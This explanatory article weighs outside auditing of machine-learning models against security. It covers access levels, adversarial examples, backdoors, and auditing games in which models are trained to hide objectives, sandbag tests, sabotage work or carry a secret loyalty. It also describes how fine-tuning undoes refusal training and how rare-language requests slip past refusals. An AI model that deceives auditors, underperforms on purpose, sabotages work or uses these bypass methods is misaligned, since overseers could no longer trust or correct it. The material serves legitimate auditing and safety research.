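# Auditability versus security when releasing machine-learning models to outside reviewers

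## What is a model audit, and why does it conflict with keeping a model secure?

A model audit is a structured check of a developer's claims about a machine-learning model, or of how well the model meets a standard, by an outside person or organization called a reviewer or auditor. Reviewers can check a model more thoroughly when they see more of it, but the same material helps people who want to fool the model, copy it or recover its training data. Developers therefore keep much of this material secret, and the public has to take many of their claims on trust.

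A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples. The weights and the architecture (the plan by which the weights combine) together determine what the model computes for any input. The surrounding code trains the model, prepares its inputs and runs it. Many systems also have verification logic, the rules or code they use to accept, reject, match or flag an input. This logic is sometimes published.

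Suppose a health insurer uses a secret model to help approve or deny claims. The model receives a claim file containing diagnosis codes, bills and scans, and returns a score. The verification logic turns the score into a decision. For example, it might pay claims that score above 0.8, deny those below 0.3, and send the rest to a clerk. In a real dispute of this kind, a November 2023 class action alleges that UnitedHealthcare used a flawed AI program to deny care to older patients on its Medicare Advantage plans, as Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the suit has since survived a major challenge and that the company has had to turn over internal information.

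### What a reviewer checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audit work into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or describes the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Auditors may take their criteria from a law, a technical standard or an ethical principle. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adds that audits miss some effects on society because those effects show only over a long period.

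At the insurer, a reviewer would probably start with accuracy, measuring how often the model denies claims that a panel of doctors would find valid. The reviewer would then check fairness, since denial rates might differ between groups of patients with the same condition. With a general-purpose model, like the one behind a chatbot, the reviewer also looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. Any model may contain hidden behaviour that never appears in ordinary use.

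Another question is whether the model in use is the one the reviewer examined. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a New York case that shows why this matters. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed a program to analyse mixed DNA samples from crime scenes, took it through state approval and began using it in criminal cases in 2011. It refused to show the source code to defence lawyers. When a federal judge ordered disclosure in 2016, a defence expert found a function that discarded data in certain circumstances without notifying the user. The expert argued that someone must have added it after the validation studies and the approval on which the courts had relied. AI systems change far more often than ordinary software like this program, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions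 can become misleading within days or weeks.

### Levels of access

The usual names for a reviewer's level of access come from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) apply them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and add their own category, outside-the-box access. The definitions of these categories often refer to activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an output. They also refer to gradients, which describe how the output, or the model's error, would change if an input or a weight changed slightly.

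| Access | What the reviewer has | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing else | Submits test claims and notes the decisions |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Also sees the score behind each decision |
| White-box | Inspects and runs the weights, activations and gradients, and can train the model further | Traces which parts of a file led to a denial |
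| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Reads the past claims used in training and the insurer's own error reports |

A reviewer can have outside-the-box access, such as access to the training data, without white-box access to the weights, and vice versa. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the reviewer can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

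The meanings of "white-box" and "grey-box" vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, includes training data in white-box access. It uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and prompts but not the model's internals. Readers therefore can't tell exactly what a reviewer received in a "white-box audit" unless the developer lists it.

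*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often work with black-box access, while a company's own teams may see everything. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under review. Casper and colleagues think it is not enough for a rigorous audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate dimension of access, and mentions that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

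### Publication, disclosure and proof

Calls to "open" a model can mean different things. One is publication, which lets anyone download the weights, the code or the verification logic. Reviewers and attackers get the same files, and the developer cannot retrieve them. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek have published at least part of their systems this way.

A developer can limit disclosure to a chosen reviewer, who signs a confidentiality agreement, perhaps works on the developer's premises, and publishes only conclusions. Brundage and colleagues build their proposal on this arrangement, and point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers and penetration testers (specialists hired to break into a company's systems). However, the reviewer may leak the secret. Bamberger and colleagues cite a complaint by TargetSmart, an American political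 data firm, which had shown source code and client information to an investment firm during negotiations. According to the complaint, the investment firm represented TargetSmart's chief competitor and leaked the material to it in breach of a confidentiality agreement. A court can award damages for such a breach but cannot undo the disclosure.

A developer may also try to keep the model secret while supplying a mathematical proof that it has some stated property. The main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing about the model except that the statement is true. Bamberger and colleagues stress that someone must still guarantee that the proof is about the object in dispute, which for the insurer is the model that actually decides the claims.

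None of these routes by itself determines the level of access. A chosen reviewer may receive only black-box access, while anyone who downloads published weights has white-box access.

### Adversarial examples and backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. The textbook case is a photograph with faint noise, invisible to a person, that leads an image classifier to name the wrong object. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Let x be a natural input and x′ the altered one. Then x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′, where D measures how far apart the two inputs are and ε is some small limit. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel. The limit is a convention that makes robustness measurable,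 but it does not suit every field. For example, someone disguising a malicious program can change as much of it as they like, provided it still does its damage.

A clinic might alter a scan so slightly that a doctor would read it the same way, but an insurer's model would score it as grounds for an expensive procedure. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of such attacks in eye care, cites a hypothetical case from Finlayson and colleagues based on official guidelines, which often require coverage of a procedure once a patient meets set criteria. This gives whoever supplies the evidence for those criteria a reason to tamper with it.

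A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a secret trigger is present. Suppose the insurer bought its model from a contractor, and one of the contractor's engineers trained it to approve any claim whose notes contain a particular meaningless reference number. The model handles every other claim as the contract requires.

Adversarial examples and backdoors are easy to confuse because both involve an unusual input that produces a wrong answer, but the fault has a different source in each case. An outsider can find an adversarial example even in a model that was trained honestly and carefully. A backdoor is planted by the trainer, or by someone who tampers with the training, and anyone who knows the trigger can use it. Defences against one may not help against the other, and Carlini and colleagues place backdoors outside the scope of defences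 against adversarial examples. A reviewer who suspects a backdoor must also consider that the developer or supplier may want the audit to fail.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find rare failures or planted behaviour. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Good test scores are also weak evidence against planted behaviour. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) showed that malicious training code can produce a model that meets standard accuracy measures while leaking a significant amount of its training data, even to someone with only black-box access.

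### The verification dilemma

Bamberger and colleagues use the term "verification dilemma" for the choice facing a party that wants to prove a fact about secret information. The party can disclose far more than the fact itself and risk misuse, or disclose nothing and leave the fact unproved.

One of their examples is the US tax authority. A 2013 government report found that its staff had used keywords in organisations' names, such as "tea party", to select applications for tax-exempt status for closer review. The public had good reason to ask whether the selection rule was biased. But a public audit would have revealed how the authority selects cases and made the selection easier to evade. Another arm of government could have audited the rule without making it public, but some people may not trust the government to audit itself. The same reasoning applies to software that flags insider trading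 or images of child abuse.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. For years the Federal Reserve kept the models behind its annual bank stress tests secret, arguing that banks could otherwise arrange their books to pass. Bamberger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, as a result, the banks' own figures diverged from the Federal Reserve's, which caused a dispute every year. The US Government Accountability Office had warned in 2016 that the lack of transparency could make the tests less effective.

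The insurer is in the same position. If it publishes the model and the thresholds, clinics can work out which claims get paid, but if it publishes nothing, a patient whose claim it has denied cannot tell whether the decision was sound.

### What the secrecy protects

Developers give several reasons for secrecy, often in one breath, and the reasons call for different safeguards.

An audit conflicts most directly with security against attack. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can examine a model's safety filters learns where they are weak and how to get past them, and an adversary could use these findings if they leaked.

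Audits can expose trade secrets to competitors. A reviewer who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and even the output probabilities available through grey-box access can reveal a model's size and architecture. Confidentiality agreements and controlled access, which other industries use routinely, address much of this concern, though not all of it, as the TargetSmart complaint shows.

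Keeping training data private protects people who are not party to the audit. The insurer's model was trained on patients' medical records, and models can memorise parts of their training data. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, point out that a developer who withholds the data and releases only some of the weights, or gives only black-box access, still runs a significant risk of exposing it. If records leak, an agreement between the insurer and the reviewer does not help the patients.

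Some claims to secrecy are weak. The New York medical examiner called its DNA program "proprietary", but Bamberger and colleagues conclude that there was no good reason to keep it secret. They add that courts generally defer when secrecy is claimed on security grounds. As a result, court-ordered disclosure has revealed flaws in few cases, but this scarcity is not evidence that secret systems are sound.

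### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Security experts have long objected to protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on a secret design and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. The key is short and its owners can change it quickly after a leak, but replacing the cipher would require new equipment and training for everyone who uses it.

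Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it because it gives a false sense of safety and excludes people who would otherwise find and report flaws. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, arguing that anyone designing a defence should assume the attacker knows how it works. They allow the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it.

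A model's weights are hard to replace and hard to protect from extraction. To replace them, the insurer would have to train a new model, and that might not help. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that different models often share a large part of their errors, so an input that fools one is likely to fool another. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares learning the weights from a model's answers to a standard attack on ciphers, in which the attacker chooses messages and studies their encryptions. Cipher designers build against that attack, while model designers aim mainly for accuracy. In an ordinary model, the weights are both the mechanism and the secret, so the insurer has no separate key to withhold while giving the reviewer everything else.

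*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a classifier with a secret, key-dependent block. It assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and training data and sees the outputs, but cannot access the block. The proposal does not address attackers with white-box access, and a reviewer with full white-box access would also have the key. The scheme therefore reduces how much must stay secret, but the model's owner would still have to trust the reviewer.

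The comparison with ciphers also fails for verification logic. Unlike a good cipher, a rule for sorting claims may work less well once it is published. If clinics learn that the insurer pays every bill below a certain sum without review, some will split their bills to stay below that sum, and the rule will lose its value even though nobody has found a flaw in the software. Hall and colleagues know of no good counterpart to this in security research. They still favour openness about such measures, because if the measures are redacted from a system's description, a reviewer is likely to come away with a significantly incomplete understanding of how the system works.

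## What can reviewers learn from weights and code that queries do not show?

Casper and colleagues were the first to argue in full that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. One wrong answer proves that a fault exists, but a reviewer can't rule out faults from any finite number of right answers without assuming something about how the model works. Query access alone gives little basis for such an assumption.

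Some researchers argue that reviewers can learn little from queries about why a model made a decision. A reviewer can change one field in an insurance claim and see whether the score moves, but explanations built this way are often misleading about what caused the decision. Asking a language model for its reasons does not help much, because the reasons it gives tend not to match the computation behind the answer. A developer who knows only which inputs cause failures can train the model on them, but this may leave the underlying fault in place.

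### What each kind of access adds

With the weights, a reviewer can run the model as often as the budget allows, without the developer seeing the tests. The reviewer can also try to trace how the weights produce an answer, and so predict how the model will behave on whole classes of untested input. Researchers have managed this for networks that perform simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues describe it as an open challenge for large models. Even with the weights, a reviewer provably cannot detect some backdoors, under assumptions that a later section explains.

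Gradients speed up the search for failures. A reviewer with black-box access has to try many alterations to a scan and watch the score to find one that the insurer's model misreads. Gradients let the reviewer skip most of that trial and error. Gradient methods also exist for text, although text is harder because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. These methods often find strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

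Activations show what information the model is using. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Queries can only provide examples of its answers, but a reviewer who sees the activations can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, the model probably does not represent the user's politics at all. That result is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adapt its answers than any number of even-handed replies. The reviewer can also alter the activations, which sometimes exposes a failure without the reviewer finding the input that causes it.

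Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability may remain. A reviewer who is allowed to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, can check whether the ability is gone or only hidden. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the refusal training. The check matters most when the weights are public or might leak, because anyone who has them can also fine-tune the model.

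Outside-the-box access lets reviewers see how the model was developed. Code and training settings can save them weeks of work, and internal test results help them decide where to look. Documentation may reveal shortcuts, such as collecting ratings from an unrepresentative group of people. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. At the insurer, reviewers could use the past claims in the training data to check whether the model had learned from clerks who wrongly denied claims.

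### Anthropic's auditing game

Casper and colleagues surveyed methods and did not compare finished audits. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made a direct comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted an objective in one of Anthropic's language models and asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general tendency to produce whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it not to disclose this tendency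 when questioned.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal feature led to the fictional documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviour, then an internal feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no feature tool | Queries suggested keywords, then a search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

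The feature tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features and lists the training texts in which each feature is most active. Teams 1 and 2 used it to trace the model's activations to the fictional documents. Team 3 had the weights but only queried the model. The model's replies mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, and the team planned to search the data for these terms. It found the documents slightly earlier through a coincidence of invented names, but Marks and colleagues think searching for the terms would have found them immediately.

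Team 3's result therefore suggests that the training data was its main advantage over Team 4. About one in 10,000 texts in the sample of general training data came from the fictional set, and finding one was enough to solve the game. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the planted behaviours, but a correct report required more than 90%. Without the data, it could not rule out that the developer had trained each odd habit directly. Queries could have succeeded in principle, since the model listed all 52 errors when someone asked about the fictional study by name.

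The internal tool mattered less than Team 1's speed suggests. Marks and colleagues later used the sentence that Team 1 had fed to the model as a search phrase, with a small unrelated model to match meanings. One of the fictional documents was the 20th closest match, and the search required no access to the model under audit. The features did have an advantage over text search, which usually failed when it started from an example of odd behaviour, such as a conversation with a needless chocolate recipe.

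Four teams are too few to rank methods, and they differed in size and experience. The game also favoured teams with access to the data, because the fictional documents stated the secret outright. If a real model picked up an unwanted objective, there might be no single document that describes it.

### AuditBench and the trouble with internal tools

People cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, so later experiments use AI agents as auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They varied how they planted the behaviour and how they trained the model not to reveal it. An agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was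 right. None of the tools searched the training data.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the target model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% using only queries, with a second model writing many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also worked through queries.

Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against disclosure, where the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with these tools. One tool that altered activations to make replies more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, because the altered models often claimed faults they did not have and the agent wasted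 effort investigating them.

Results for individual behaviours are also uneven. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation. Conversation exposed this in one of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in eight, and two query tools in 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A query tool exposed this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of these models, and no internal tool helped.

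These figures measure how well an agent uses internal evidence, so they may understate what the evidence contains. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often neglected a useful tool or failed to turn a good clue into the right guess. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes a similar problem in written audits. An AI auditor given internal evidence cited it more often, but its claims had weaker support, and it could write a plausible report even from shuffled evidence that did not belong to the case. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also reports no convincing benefit from giving an automated auditor records of the model's earlier conversations. The agent in AuditBench ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might use the same tools better.

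How much internal tools appear to help also depends on the baseline. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), internal tools significantly raised an auditor's success, but the auditor without them saw only a prompt and the model's response. AuditBench compared its tools with an agent that could hold whole conversations, which is harder to beat and closer to what a real reviewer could do.

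Query-based audits are more likely to miss a bias that a model acts on without mentioning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested 163 models with planted biases in clinical reasoning and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often a query-based audit succeeded. In all these studies, researchers planted the behaviours through narrow training. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, nobody knows whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

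### When weights are not enough

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI ran a game in which auditors could look inside models but did not know how the models had been trained. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below their real ability on a test. The other three were harmless but had distracting quirks, such as heavy use of double negatives.

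The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes of the activations, and judged one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and accused all three harmless ones. A probe had correctly flagged one underperforming model, but the quirks also caused false positives, so the auditors did not know when to trust it.

The auditors then received up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models. They judged two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove concealment.

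The right to fine-tune thus helped reviewers measure a model's capability much more than it helped them detect deliberate underperformance. They can train a model on a few examples and measure again, whether or not it was underperforming, but they still lack a reliable test of whether it was doing so on purpose. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that such underperformance could point to other deceptive behaviour, and that the promising detection methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. The game cannot give a general success rate because it involved only one team of auditors and a handful of models, and the models' makers had set out to defeat the auditors.

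Access to the training data might have settled some of these cases. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that auditors who could only query models with a planted political loyalty found nothing until they knew whom the models favoured, while an AI monitor that read the training data flagged suspicious examples. This check depends on the developer handing over all the data, and a developer with something to hide could leave those examples out.

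### When queries are enough

Queries can expose serious misconduct if the model does not hide it. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five through conversations and simulated tasks, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher read a selection of these and correctly classified all five models within two hours.

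The automated agent alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had marked individual transcripts correctly but lost the evidence in its averages and summaries. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result is weak evidence about models like the one in the 2025 auditing game.

Queries also work well on simple prediction models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They also made 24 flawed copies, including some that underestimated the risk for one group of patients and others that treated a known danger as protective. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited every model three times using only queries and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies. All three failures were on the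 same copy, which had the smallest flaw of its kind.

Access to the weights hardly helped. For two of the models, Liu and Yang also gave the auditor the weights and asked for a formula that reproduced the model's scores. Formulas produced with the weights accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the scores, compared with 94.7% for those produced without them. This is unsurprising for this kind of model, because someone who can choose all 25 inputs and see an exact score can work out most of what the model does. No reviewer can do this with a chatbot, because it accepts any text.

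Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% still failed the test they had set in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small. The auditor also knew which three kinds of problem to report, and a short program written to find those three kinds caught all 24 flaws. Neither the audit nor the program shows how well queries would uncover a kind of flaw that nobody had thought of.

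According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, black-box audits also work the same way whatever the model's design, carry fewer risks for the developer, and produce results that match how the system behaves in practice. Reviewers do not always get even black-box access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

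### Which model is answering?

Query results reflect a system's behaviour only if the queries reach that system. A customer who pays for a particular language model through an online interface sees only the answers, and the provider can save money by running a cheaper substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to do this. The provider might store the weights at lower precision or send a random share of requests to a smaller model. It might also recognise questions from well-known benchmarks and use the advertised model only for those.

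Purpose-built tests face the same problem. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that if a test relies on unusual queries, a dishonest provider can spot them and route them to the genuine model. The provider can also mix several models, which makes the pattern of answers harder to distinguish from the genuine model's. The paper proposes a test for models with published weights, so that a reviewer can compare the provider's answers with those of a genuine copy.

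A reseller's customers do not know where each request goes. *KBF* (2026) cites studies that found deceptive claims about models on unofficial interfaces. Its own test uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint and compares the reseller's fingerprint with the one from the developer's official interface. The test has to allow for innocent differences, such as another system prompt (the standing instructions a provider adds) or a lower limit on answer length, so a mismatch alone does not prove that the reseller substituted another model.

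The insurer's model is secret, so an outside reviewer has no genuine copy or official interface to compare the audited model with. The insurer could show the reviewer a lenient model during the audit and use a harsher one on patients. The reviewer's figures would then accurately describe a model that the insurer doesn't use on patients.

A developer could also keep the right model and fake its answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, where the dishonest developer replied to some queries with the model's response to a different input. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a faked answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector given only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5 even with more queries. Access to the model's raw output score raised the detector's score by 0.08 on average, the last internal layer added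 another 0.06, and the first layer another 0.05. A developer could in principle fake the internal values too, but it is harder to keep the fakes consistent across many layers.

A reviewer cannot tell from the weights alone whether the developer is running the disclosed model or a different one. To check, the reviewer can run real past claims through the disclosed model and compare its decisions with the letters that patients received. Proofs of inference and sealed hardware, covered in later sections, are meant to link the model to its answers without revealing the weights.

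### Matching access to the question

The insurer's reviewer could measure error rates and differences between groups without the weights or the training data. Goyal and colleagues had detectors estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions in 1,650 small classifiers. With a reasonably large detector, using more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Deeper access adds little here because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. For these measurements, a reviewer should ask for more queries, realistic test claims and evidence that the answers come from the model in use.

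Reviewers need the training data to find out where a behaviour came from, such as whether someone tampered with the training, whether the model learned from unlawful material, or whether an odd habit was deliberate. In the 2025 auditing game, the query-only team failed, while the team that combined queries with the data succeeded in a seventh of the time. This evidence comes from planted behaviours that left traces in particular documents, and it is weaker for faults that build up from many small influences.

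The case for white-box access is strongest for questions about what a model could do beyond its ordinary behaviour, such as how it responds to the worst possible input or what it can do after a little more training. A developer can let a reviewer fine-tune the model without handing over a copy, so answering even these questions need not require publishing the model.

It is less clear how much access to a model's internals helps reviewers detect hidden motives and false statements. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on four language models to recognise false answers to questions that the model otherwise answered correctly. Adding activations from the layer nearest the output raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, and layers further from the output added almost nothing. Detectors trained on 100 examples with that one layer scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for detectors trained on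 3,000 examples of text without it. A reviewer may therefore get most of the benefit from a small part of the model's internals. But even with full access, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that the detectors had not seen in training, and for one kind, more access made the result worse. A reviewer who does not know in advance what kind of deception to look for cannot yet rely on such a detector, with or without the weights.

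## What do attackers gain when weights or code are published?

Published weights give an attacker the same gradients and activations that help a reviewer search for failures. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) surveys the main attacks on open models and concludes that all of them also work to some extent on closed models, but with more difficulty. The added difficulty varies greatly between attacks. Separately, people can game published rules.

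### Why gradients help an attacker

Someone who wants to fool a model unnoticed needs a small change to the input that causes a large error. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, give the standard formula:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, f is the model, and D(x, x′) is the size of the change, as before. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. In training, developers adjust the weights to reduce the loss on fixed examples, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The gradient gives the direction of the adjustment in both cases, and anyone with the weights can compute it for every pixel of an image at once.

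The textbook account of why tiny changes can matter so much comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose that no input may change by more than ε. The most damaging change raises each input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each input that has a negative weight by ε. All these changes push the score the same way, so it moves by

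ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With three inputs, weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and ε = 0.01, the score moves by only 0.006. A picture with 10,000 pixels and the same average absolute weight, 0.2, has a sum of 2,000, so the score moves by 20. No pixel has changed by more than 0.01, but there are thousands of them and their effects add up.

Random noise does much less damage than a targeted change of the same size because its effects mostly cancel out. If all 10,000 weights are about 0.2 in size and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.2, a hundredth as much. The attacker's advantage comes from knowing the sign of each weight.

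Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see but leaves the digits readable. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on the altered ones.

It is less clear that the same account explains failures in deep networks. It assumes that these networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly near any one input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many separate linear regions between an original image and its altered version, which contradicts this assumption. Gradients are still useful to an attacker, who can recompute them after each small step. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a single step fooled ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on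 99.6%. Both tests allowed the same total change, about 6% of the brightness range per pixel.

### How much does secrecy protect?

An attacker without the weights has two main options, which *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) defines. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different model, called a surrogate, and hopes they also fool the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends inputs to the target and uses its outputs to estimate the gradient or find where its decision changes.

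Transfer is unreliable if the attacker reuses a method that works well on the surrogate. The ten-step examples that fooled ResNet-50 almost every time fooled seven other ordinary image classifiers only 7.5% to 36.5% of the time. A later method, built for transfer, raised these rates to between 46.3% and 84.6%. With this method, the three convolutional networks, which share ResNet-50's general design, were fooled more than 80% of the time, and the four transformers were fooled less often.

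Attacks built on an open model can also work on closed commercial models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used the open model ALBEF to create altered pairs of images and captions. They sent the pairs to four closed OpenAI models and asked whether each image matched its caption. One established attack succeeded about 69% of the time on two GPT-4.1 models, and 33% and 47% on two GPT-5 models. All four were small models from older generations, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest current models.

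Measuring what the weights add requires comparing attacks with and without them on the same target. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) made this comparison for image classifiers, with each pixel changed by at most 1.6% of the brightness range. The models in the table had all been through adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the model to classify them correctly.

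| What the attacker uses | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 51% | 44% | 26% |
| Queries only | 21% | 16% | 9% |
| An ordinary surrogate only | 2% | 3% | 1% |

*Share of images on which the strongest attack of each kind succeeded, from Djilani and colleagues.*

On these hardened models, an attacker with the weights succeeded about two and a half to three times as often as one limited to queries. Secrecy protected an ordinary ResNet-50 without adversarial training much less. A transfer attack fooled that model on about 90% of images without any access to it, although the surrogate had a similar design. A developer who keeps the weights secret but skips the hardening is therefore still badly exposed.

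The low figures for transfer also depend on the surrogate. When Djilani and colleagues replaced ordinary surrogates with published hardened models, one attack's success rate against Swin-L rose from 0.5% to 8.2%, and the rate for an attack that combines surrogates with queries rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Hardened surrogates made attacks on ordinary models less successful, so an attacker has to guess whether the target is hardened. But a developer who publishes a well-defended model also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other well-defended models.

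Success rates don't measure the risk of being caught. A query attack sends many inputs to the target, and the operator can log them, limit their number or close the account. Someone who has downloaded the weights can practise in private and submit only the finished example. A clinic with a copy of the insurer's model could test thousands of versions of a scan and send the insurer only one.

Published code also helps attackers. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* notes that many defences against adversarial examples failed once attackers knew how they worked. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for large language models in *Can Open Be Too Open?* They find some evidence that access to a model's guardrails, the filters around it, makes attacks more successful. An attacker who knows how a developer filters training data can also write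 poisoned documents that pass the filter. Published training data shows which languages are rare in it, and harmful requests in those languages more often get past a model's refusals. But code is also the part of a release that outsiders can review most like ordinary software. Some models on public platforms have come with malicious loading scripts, which outsiders could spot by reading the code.

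### Gaming a published rule

A clinic that splits a bill to stay below a published limit is gaming the rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their home. The number predicts success at school, but parents who know it counts can raise it by filling an attic with unread books.

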